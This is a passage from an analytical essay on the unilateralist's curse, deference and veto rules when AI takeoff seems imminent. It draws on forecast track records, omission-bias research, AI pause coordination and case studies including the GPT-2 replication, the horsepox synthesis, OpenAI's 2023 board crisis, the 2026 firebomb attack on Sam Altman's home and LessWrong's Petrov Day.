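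Much of the alarm of November 2026 also came from one source. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest reason they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Constantin writes that Christiano also cited a METR finding about Anthropic, probably the same one, along with hundreds of new mathematical results from AI. Someone who read both warnings could easily have taken the second as confirmation of the first. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and if the true figure is near 1.3, many people became too alarmed at the same time.

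### Whether insiders see better evidence

People also agree when they have seen the same good evidence. Two doctors looking at an X-ray will agree more often than two people in the waiting room, and people don't trust the diagnosis less because both doctors relied on the same evidence.

The Anthropic survey gives this explanation some support. Staff and the public had similar views of what AI could already do. They also saw much the same link between AI taking over their own work and higher unemployment, so the staff don't seem to hold an unusual theory of the economy. But 59% of Anthropic's staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who used it at work. People who have watched their own jobs change that much have a reason to expect more change.

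One problem with trusting this experience is that people who already expected rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. Lifland used to allow for this, and in 2021 he assumed that people interested in AI and its safety leaned towards early dates.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much more valuable AI made their work. On average they answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times a year later. METR's own employees, who are also insiders, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew of its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

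But the same organisation then produced the estimate that surprised many people in November. That estimate is harder to dismiss than employees' impressions of their own work, and it suggests that the people inside Anthropic were right to think something had changed.

Even perfect knowledge of AI progress would be only part of what a unilateralist needs to know. Someone who works on an unreleased model may well have the best available view of when takeoff will come, but that gives her no special insight into how Congress would respond to a leak or whether a rival would speed up after sabotage. Even if 91% of her colleagues agreed on those questions, they would not be experts on them either.

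### How the forecasts have turned out

A track record is the obvious evidence for whether people share an insight or an error. The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record for its two best-known forecasters. The table gives the year by which each thought artificial general intelligence was as likely as not to arrive. The forecasters reconstructed some of the early figures later.

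| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

Both started with late dates and brought them forward by decades. Lifland says that in 2022 he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two well-known tests of mathematics and general knowledge. During 2025 both pushed their dates several years later. Some newspapers then reported that a prediction of doom in 2027 had been postponed. The AI Futures Project objects that it was never confident about 2027, and that several articles compared an old most likely year with a newer median, which is a different statistic.

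AI progress was at first slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this figure to about 75% in July, when more data had come in. They had expected the best score on a standard programming test to reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded their forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

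Other forecasters made similar mistakes that year. In a survey of predictions for 2025, participants expected a score of 88% on the same programming test by December, but the result was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI, a research group, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores, so their test predictions for 2025 were probably the least accurate.

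In 2026 the errors went the other way. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before that, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a chance of under 4% to that much acceleration by November. They now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They wrote the update quickly and accept that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

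More cautious forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a person, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of an Anthropic model. If task length doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo had estimated in April, AI would have passed the experts' forecast by the end of May.

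Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that events would clearly refute Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027. That may well prove right, but it also predicted that AI would speed up research engineering inside the companies perhaps twofold by early 2027. If METR's estimate that AI made AI research as a whole 1.7 times faster is right, the companies had probably passed that point by November 2026, because a speedup of that size requires making engineers much more than 1.7 times as productive.

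The record doesn't support a simple correction in either direction. Ilya Sutskever's three-year forecast of 2017 was too early, while most forecasts made before 2022 now look much too late. Someone who had learned from 2025 to add a few years to every alarming forecast would have been badly wrong in 2026. If takeoff comes in the next year or two, the late errors were also the larger ones, but nobody can score those forecasts yet.

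The record is clearer about how far the errors are shared. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts started decades apart, but both moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, often because of the same few measurements. Anyone who took an irreversible step in January 2025 because Kokotajlo's median was 2027 would have seen that median move to 2030 by November. A year after that, they would have seen the whole group settle on 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

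When one report changes many forecasts, many people become readier to act in the same month. Suppose five patient people think the chance of losing an opportunity within a year is 10%, and a new estimate persuades them all that it is 50%. In the earlier model of waiting, the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 rises from 14% to 41%. If the estimate is wrong, they can't discover the mistake by asking one another, because all five were persuaded by it.

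## When deferring does harm

Asking colleagues helps little if they share the asker's mistake, and it can do harm if it lets a single doubter stop something good. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the beloved god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

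### One refusal among five

Suppose a step needs the consent of five people and its true value is +1. As before, each person's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and each consents if their estimate is above zero. Each person wrongly refuses 15.9% of the time, so the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58%. Under a majority vote, the five would reject the step only 3% of the time.

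Requiring everyone's consent reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic person decides instead of the most optimistic. In a group of five, if steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, requiring unanimity gains an average of 0.21 per step, the same as letting anyone go ahead. Picking one member at random to decide would gain 0.34. Compared with letting anyone act, unanimity prevents more harmful steps but also blocks more beneficial ones. These figures don't include the cost of the time it takes to get all five to agree.

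Informal deference can easily become a requirement for unanimity. An engineer who decides never to publish while any colleague objects gives every colleague a veto.

The United Nations Security Council is the best-known body with vetoes. It has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones can block a resolution. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments up to the end of 2025, so at least 208 of the drafts, nearly four-fifths, received only one veto. In June 2025, for example, the United States blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other fourteen members supported, as UN Geneva's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza* (2025) reports. In April 2026, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026), eleven members voted for a draft on the security of shipping in the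 Strait of Hormuz. China and Russia both vetoed it, though either veto would have been enough. The count of vetoes leaves out decisions that the Council never made because a member threatened a veto.

The Soviet Union and its successor Russia have cast 155 vetoes and the United States 94, together 78% of those with a known author. Honest, random misjudgement would have spread vetoes fairly evenly among the five countries. American vetoes most often protected Israel, and Russia vetoed all 18 drafts on Syria that have been blocked by veto since 2011. National interest probably explains much of this, though lasting biases in governments' beliefs would produce the same pattern. When the United States vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements, it argued that the resolution would obstruct peace talks, and it may have believed this.

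The Council's history also shows why people accept vetoes. In its predecessor, the League of Nations, any member of the council could block action, which led to gridlock. The UN's founders kept the veto for the great powers alone, because those powers would not have joined without it. Blocked resolutions may be worth accepting if the alternative is an organisation without its strongest members, or a war between them.

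### The pull towards doing nothing

People often judge harm more severely when someone causes it by acting than when someone lets it happen. Psychologists call this omission bias. In a 1990 experiment, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child.

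Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) report that most people answered well below 9. Their average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000 and leave the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000.

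People were more reluctant to vaccinate when information was missing, even if they had no way of getting it. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012), a reprint of the study, Ritov and Baron describe a version in which only members of a particular risk group could die from the vaccine. The overall risk was the same and no available test could show who belonged to the group, but fewer people were willing to vaccinate.

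Other researchers dispute how general omission bias is. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. A clear majority of both groups said yes. Connolly and Reb argue that the way earlier studies asked the question made people look more reluctant than they were, and that choices depend more on which outcome people expect to regret. The decision-maker's role also matters. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked 2,399 people to decide about vaccination against a deadly flu, where the vaccine was the safer option. Only 48% of those who imagined themselves as patients chose it, compared with between 63% and 73% of those who imagined themselves as a doctor or medical director.

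The evidence about blame is firmer. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) tested 313 people in a repeat of a related 1991 experiment, following a plan published in advance. A tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. People thought recommending it was worse, by a little under half a standard deviation. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some sign that weaker results had gone unpublished. The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions.

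An official or chief executive who has no omission bias may still do nothing, because others will probably forgive them more readily for allowing a disaster than for causing one. There is some evidence that omission bias also affects real choices. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which people who showed more omission bias in an imaginary case were less likely to get a free flu vaccination.

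This reluctance is useful when anyone can take a step alone. If five people all underrate a step by half a unit, the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 falls from 58% to 29%. Lewis and colleagues' participants, who disliked sole responsibility but still acted too readily, seem to have been in roughly this position. But when a step needs everyone's consent, the same reluctance makes the veto problem worse. The chance that at least one of the five blocks a step worth +1 rises from 58% to 84%.

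A norm of deference adds to whatever reluctance people already have. Five people with unbiased estimates do well with a bar of 1.13, at which they miss 5% of steps worth +1. If they underrate every step by half a unit and apply the same bar, they miss 22%. They would still do slightly better on average than if they ignored the curse, because they would also take fewer harmful steps, but they would do better with a bar of 0.63. To avoid counting the same caution twice, people who oppose a step can follow the advice in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* and argue from the specific harm the step would do.

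People who expect an imminent takeoff may not share this reluctance to act. Contrary to older research, Jamison and colleagues found that people expected somewhat more regret after harmful inaction than after harmful action. Someone who vividly imagines having done nothing before a catastrophe may lean towards acting, and would then need to meet the full bar for action.

### When the status quo is moving

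In most disputes, putting off a decision leaves things roughly as they were. When biologists postponed their riskiest DNA experiments in 1974, nobody did those experiments while the scientists argued. In a fast takeoff, however, AI companies would keep building while everyone else deliberated. A dangerous training run might finish while a committee spent six months considering whether to allow it.

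When keeping the status quo requires action, a reluctance to act and a preference for the status quo favour different choices. Ritov and Baron tested this in 1992 by giving people hypothetical choices in which the status quo would change unless they acted. People tended to favour doing nothing and letting the change happen. These were everyday choices, not decisions about civilisation, and a later study did find a separate attachment to the status quo. Even so, the result suggests that people who dislike drastic change may still let it happen if preventing it requires action.

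A slow consultation can work as a veto even if nobody votes no. Suppose an engineer expects takeoff in eight months on average, with the same chance of it starting each week if it hasn't already, and wants five colleagues' approval to send a safety warning to a regulator. Four reply the same day, and the fifth takes three months. By then, on the engineer's forecast, there is a 31% chance that the takeoff has begun and the warning is useless. A colleague who wanted to stop the warning could leave the message unanswered.

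Waiting still has option value in a takeoff, but only if it remains possible to act later. Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes here in a personal capacity, makes this point about slowing AI down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He especially wants humanity to be able to stop if evidence shows that it must, and he calls creating that ability "building the brakes". A government undecided about a pause therefore has a reason to start work on inspections and chip tracking now, because if it waits until it has decided, it may no longer be able to pause.

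### A pause as initiative and as veto

Any AI company can continue building alone, whereas a worldwide pause may fail if one company refuses. People who are trying to be cautious can give opposite advice, depending on whether they see continuing or pausing as the initiative. Those who see continuing as the initiative will tell companies to hold back, because each could take a dangerous step without the others' agreement. Those who see the pause as the initiative will advise against it until everyone agrees, because it is costly and untried.

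The choice of default strongly affects the results. The table assumes that five companies make errors independently and that the right choice is one unit better than the wrong one.

| Rule for five companies | Pausing is right, but at least one builds | Building is right, but all stop |
|---|---|---|
| Companies may build unless all five agree to pause | 58% | 0.01% |
| Companies must stop unless all five agree to build | 0.01% | 58% |
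| The majority decides for all | 3% | 3% |

Only the majority vote gives the same result whichever option people call the initiative. The rule in the top row is closest to the present situation, though nobody chose it. It came about because no one needs permission to build AI.

One can avoid being misled by the label by asking what a single actor could bring about against the wishes of all the others. An AI company can usually bring about more building, while a crucial supplier may be able to bring about a pause. Carlsmith notes that the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC. If one of them stopped deliveries because it feared AI, it would impose a slowdown on everyone else, and under the principle of conformity it should be more hesitant to do so.

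Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint that several must coordinate. A company in the lead can "burn" its lead by slowing down to work on safety while it is still ahead. Irving's proposal for a unilateral pause is close to this. A company can also drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Neither step needs anyone else's consent. But a lead may last only a few months, and the companies that stay in the race remain dangerous.

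Collective restraint could last longer, but any one party can again veto it by refusing to take part. Within a country, a government can remove that veto by making the rules binding on every company. No authority can do the same between countries, so Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic about it.

He also questions the common assumption that rivals will always race. In his example, you face a 50% risk of extinction if you build a superintelligence and your rival doesn't, and 60% if your rival builds it first. If you both go slowly, the risk is 10%. If your rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too. But if your rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the advantage of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will chase hares if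 they doubt one another.

The trust needed to hold back depends on how the rivals value the outcomes. Suppose you value extinction at 0, a future under your own control at 1, one under your rival's control at 0.5 and a shared one at 0.75, and that if both of you rush, each is equally likely to finish first. You should then hold back if you think there is at least a 46% chance that your rival will too. Each side's pessimism about the other can therefore cause the race that both fear. But Carlsmith warns that this reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because it will rush whatever the other does. The less worried side then decides for both, as in the unilateralist's curse.

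A pause can sometimes work even if one party refuses to join. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a holdout with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to reach the level at which the leader had stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause because fewer people would be doing research, or faster if AI did the research. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. Scholars of international relations often claim that the least enthusiastic party sets the limit for everyone, but Hovi and Sprinz argue in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that this does not always hold. In an AI pause,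 how much an unenthusiastic party limits the others depends largely on how many chips it has.

Some refusals would be sincere. Carlsmith supports serious efforts at restraint but worries that enforcing it worldwide could concentrate power dangerously, or let authoritarian governments catch up with democracies. Delay would also prolong other risks. He puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he estimates that another year's pause would have to lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on whether one counts future generations. He expects the first few years of a pause to meet this threshold easily, but thinks decades of pausing might not.

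The veto problem can therefore return at the end of a pause. If development could resume only after nearly every expert agreed it was safe, a few pessimists could keep the pause going long after it had stopped reducing the risk. Carlsmith criticises some supporters of a pause for demanding this sort of consensus, or even a formal proof of safety.

### Asking the refuser to yield

Bostrom and colleagues' principle addresses this problem directly, because it applies to blocking a step as well as taking one, and so doesn't require people to respect every objection. Someone who can veto a step should ask what it would be worth if everyone else were in favour and their own estimate were the lowest. For five people, the threshold is the earlier one with the sign reversed, so each should block the step only if their estimate is below −1.13. The chance that at least one of them blocks a step worth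 +1 then falls from 58% to 8%. Likewise, a company that could wreck a pause by building should become less willing to build. This holds whether its choice is described as building or as refusing to pause, since the two are the same act.

This answers the charge that the principle is biased towards inaction, but it leaves practical difficulties. The first is that a veto can be hard to recognise. A government that votes against a resolution knows it is using a veto, but a company that carries on with its usual work may not think of itself as blocking anything. The reasons to hesitate before a dramatic act are also easier to see than the reasons to hesitate before refusing to join one.

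The principle also works less well if even one person ignores it. If four of the five use the lower bar and the fifth still refuses whenever their own estimate is negative, the chance of blocking a good step rises from 8% to 21%. The Security Council's record gives little reason to expect vetoers to yield voluntarily. In 2022 the General Assembly, which includes every member state, decided to meet whenever someone casts a veto, which puts pressure on the vetoer to explain itself. The rule may have prevented some vetoes, but it hasn't made them rare. In 2024 vetoes stopped seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986. Groups can also change the voting rule so that an ordinary "no" isn't automatically a veto, as Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, recommend.

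The principle applies mainly to people who care about the common good. A company that refuses to pause because it expects to win the race has no reason to follow the principle, and the others can learn very little from its refusal about whether the pause is a good idea.

### When deference costs more than it saves

Deference is most likely to do harm when it requires everyone's consent and time is short. Requiring unanimity gains no more per step than letting anyone act alone, so it becomes the worse rule if any opportunity is lost while waiting for the last person to agree. The gap widens when missing a good step is worse than taking a harmful one. If it is nine times as bad, requiring unanimity among five people does about nine times as much harm as letting any one of them act alone.

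But even with those stakes, a majority vote does only about half as much harm as letting anyone act, if people's errors are independent and there is time to vote. Someone who expects an imminent takeoff therefore has a good argument against waiting for every colleague to agree, but that argument gives little support for acting without asking them.

One also has less reason to defer to people who stand to lose from the step or may be protecting themselves from blame, because their objections are weaker evidence that it would do harm. This is part of the case for whistleblowers who reveal what their managers have hidden.

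Finally, deferring can be the riskier choice when an action is easy to reverse but the consequences of inaction are not. A company that suspends its training run for a month can start again, having lost a month of its lead. If it waits until four rivals agree to stop too, all five may spend the month training, and one of them may build a system that nobody can switch off.

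## What happened when individuals and small groups acted or held back

A company can reverse a pause, but many of the steps that worry people can't be undone once one person takes them. According to the models, such steps become likely when enough people can act alone, even if most of them judge the steps correctly. This is hard to check against real events because outsiders seldom learn who else could have acted or why they didn't.

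### A student's copy of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but released only the smallest version. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared that people would misuse the larger versions and wanted time to study the small one first. Many commentators dismissed this as a publicity stunt.

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, thought OpenAI was wrong and set out to copy the largest version. He had never worked with this kind of model. Google lent him the computing power through a research programme, and he spent about 200 hours and at most €800 of his own money. In early June, Leahy announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he would release the copy on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

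Leahy read every reply, and many, perhaps most, supported him. Three OpenAI employees talked to him for an hour. He learned that the company had debated its decision more than the announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He came to accept that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then developers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. On 13 June, a week after publishing his case for release, Leahy (2019) announced that he would keep the model to himself.

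Leahy still stood by most of his original arguments, so his holding back was close to what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference, in which people keep their own beliefs but don't act on them alone. He wasn't deferring to a majority, though, and might well have gone ahead if he had decided by counting the replies.

By consulting others, Leahy also learned that he had misjudged his model. His *Addendum* reports that, with OpenAI's help, he found his copy of GPT-2 to be much weaker than the original. On a standard test of predicting text from Wikipedia, it scored 43.8 against GPT-2's 18.7, where lower is better. He had assumed that similar code and hardware would produce a similar model, and he admitted that he "got cold feet" and acted rashly. He estimated that the copy was no more dangerous than the small version OpenAI had already released.

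Some readers suspected that Leahy found it easier to hold back once he discovered that his copy was poor, since releasing it would have impressed nobody. But Leahy said the discovery had tempted him to release the model, because a weak one could do little harm.

Many people besides him could have acted. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had publicly released a model of the largest size. Several other developers were also holding back their bigger models.

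Soon afterwards, a group at Brown University released a full-size copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language models built it, using about $50,000 worth of computing power. It did about as well as the original on most tests. The group reasoned that so many people could do the same that secrecy offered little protection, and that models like this were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success.

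Restraint by Leahy and several groups kept a full-size copy from the public for only a few months, as the unilateralist's curse would lead one to expect.

OpenAI released the full model itself in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The company acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model, which was already public. The Brown group's release therefore probably did little harm, and Leahy's would have done even less.

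Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI employees who had talked to Leahy, later wrote that someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison notes that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. In a passage reproduced in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark recommends a few policies that would be good in any future over a confident bet on one. Taking an irreversible step because takeoff is expected by a certain date would be such a bet.

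Developers still withhold models. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a consortium of technology companies because the model could find serious flaws in major operating systems, according to the podcast episode *Anthropic's Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026). The danger was much better established than GPT-2's had been, but as with GPT-2, the restriction protects people only until a less cautious developer builds a similar model.

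### The horsepox virus

In 2016 David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a virus that is closely related to smallpox and no longer exists in nature. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reports that Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work, hoping it would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. A vaccination campaign had wiped out smallpox by 1980, and KPBS (2018) notes that the virus is now supposed to exist in only two places, secure laboratories in the United States and Russia.

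Critics feared that synthesizing horsepox virus would help somebody recreate smallpox. The team published its paper in January 2018, and Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) said that it crossed a red line. A month later, Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that everyone should leave alone.

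The horsepox case fits the curse only if other scientists had considered the experiment and decided against it, and there is little public evidence that they had. Other virologists may have lacked the money or the interest. Tonix also had a commercial motive. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall point out that a successful vaccine could benefit from a US government incentive that offers faster review by the drug regulator.

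Experts also disagreed about whether the work did more harm than good. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. DiEuliis and colleagues were less alarmed about the risk because they thought such viruses would remain technically difficult to make even after publication, which would limit misuse by some groups.

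Nobody involved faced the kind of deadline that people expecting takeoff perceive. Smallpox had been eradicated decades earlier and the US government already had a vaccine stockpile, so spending a year consulting critics would probably have done little harm. The strongest argument for speed was that somebody else would do it eventually, which was also the Brown students' argument for releasing their model.

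*Science* and *Nature Communications* reportedly rejected the paper. *PLOS One* then accepted it after a committee there had considered the risks. Submitting to journals is also a unilateralist situation, because an author can keep submitting a paper until one journal accepts it. The journal with the most favourable view therefore decides whether the public sees it.

No one is known to have used the horsepox paper to recreate smallpox, but the paper appears to have affected norms. Several biosecurity experts and *The Washington Post* criticised it in 2018. Koblentz (2020) reports in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, hardly anyone seemed to notice. The first company to act alone had apparently made the second such step look normal, which is the reverse of the precedent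 Leahy hoped to set.

*Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) uses horsepox as an example of the danger from privately funded research. The threat of losing grants backed up the DNA guidelines of the 1970s, but a laboratory with a corporate sponsor has little to fear from that threat.

### OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back after five days.

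More detailed reasons came out later. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had hidden his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund and given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. *Anthropic’s Cybersecurity Shock Wave* also features two *New Yorker* writers, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, whose 2026 investigation documented what they considered patterns of deception by Altman.

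The case resembles the curse in that the directors had the legal power to act without asking anyone else and apparently believed they were serving OpenAI's mission. But no single optimist decided for the rest, because a majority of the board voted for the dismissal, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. The dismissal was also largely reversible, and there is no good evidence that the directors thought takeoff was near. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

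The vote was less informative than four separate judgements would have been. Sutskever testified that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. If the other directors relied heavily on his memo, an error in it could have misled all of them. The law firm found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

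OpenAI's directors discussed removing Altman in secret. Sutskever said he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. But secrecy also kept the directors from learning how the staff would react, and the staff's reaction decided the outcome. The directors may have been right about Altman even though they misjudged whether they could remove him.

### The attack on Altman's home

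Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters the same morning. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the federal complaint alleges that he had a document in which he wrote about planning to kill Altman and about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI.

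The suspect seems to have thought that little time was left. Goldman reports that a post linked to him, dated 3 December 2025, on the public chat server of the campaign group Pause AI said "We are close to midnight, it’s time to actually act." Those words don't mention violence, and many people who feel the same urgency write to their legislators. Pause AI says he posted 34 messages in two years and that none explicitly called for violence.

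Pause AI and Stop AI condemned the attack, and both say they prohibit violence. Stop AI says that Moreno-Gama once joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He got a firm "yes" and stopped posting there. That exchange, months before the attack, is the nearest thing to consultation in the public record. If the charges are true, he carried out the attack knowing that the people who shared his fears rejected violence.

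Stop AI had already had its own dispute over nonviolence. In 2025 one of its founders allegedly assaulted another leader during an argument in which the founder reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. That November OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that the founder had threatened to murder people at its offices. The founder then disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote in April. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025 and has always been committed to nonviolence. A group can refuse to go along with a member and expel them, but it then has even less influence over what they do.

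Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August at a hearing on 8 July. Moreno-Gama's lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of ordinary prosecution), but the defence was not seeking it at that stage.

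If the defence is right about the psychosis, the case is weak evidence about how a healthy person decides whether to take drastic action when time seems short. It would still be relevant to the unilateralist's curse, because illness can move a person's judgement very far from the average.

In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) reports an allegation that the suspect in the attack on Altman's home wanted to set an example for others to follow, and he warns of copycats. He groups the attack with other violence against technology, including a shooting in Indianapolis a few days earlier that was reportedly linked to a planned data centre. Most of the violence he describes has no clear connection to takeoff. The attack didn't stop OpenAI's work, and some supporters of the industry used it to blame AI's critics.

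### Petrov Day on LessWrong

In all of these cases, the number of people who could have acted is a guess, but the internet forum LessWrong has run an exercise in which the organisers roughly know the number. Each 26 September, its users commemorate Stanislav Petrov's refusal to report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm. Since 2019, the forum has several times given many users the power to take down its front page.

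*Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) describes the first attempt, when about 125 trusted users received secret codes. The *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) covers a joint exercise with a second site, the EA Forum. In 2022 the organisers replaced the codes with an anonymous button. At first only users with very high karma, a score based on how other users rate their posts, could press it, but the required score fell through the day. The *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* (2022) begins its account of the results with "We died. Twice." The *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (2024) describes a simulated conflict between two sides with a few players.

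| Year | Who could act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 125 users with codes | The page stayed up; 18 people without valid codes tried to take it down |
| 2020 | About 275 users with codes | One user took the page down |
| 2021 | 200 users with codes, 100 from each site | Both sites stayed up |
| 2022 | Anyone with enough karma, anonymously | The page went down twice, the first time because of a software bug |
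| 2024 | A small cast of players | The game apparently ended without a nuclear war |

The 2020 failure began when somebody posing as an administrator told several users that the site would go down unless enough of them entered their codes, and gave some of them 30 minutes to do it. One user believed the message and entered his code, which took the page down. The organisers had chosen people who seemed well-intentioned and had not considered that somebody might trick one of them. Urgency can make a harmful step look like a way to prevent harm, and someone who believes only minutes remain has little time to check.

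From 2019 to 2021 the organisers sent out about 600 codes, and one recipient used a code to take down a page. If each recipient independently had a 1-in-600 chance of doing so, someone would take down the page 37% of the time in a group of 275 and 81% of the time in a group of a thousand, the size the organisers hoped to reach one day. One failure is too few for a good estimate, but the calculation illustrates how reliable each person must be for a large group to be safe.

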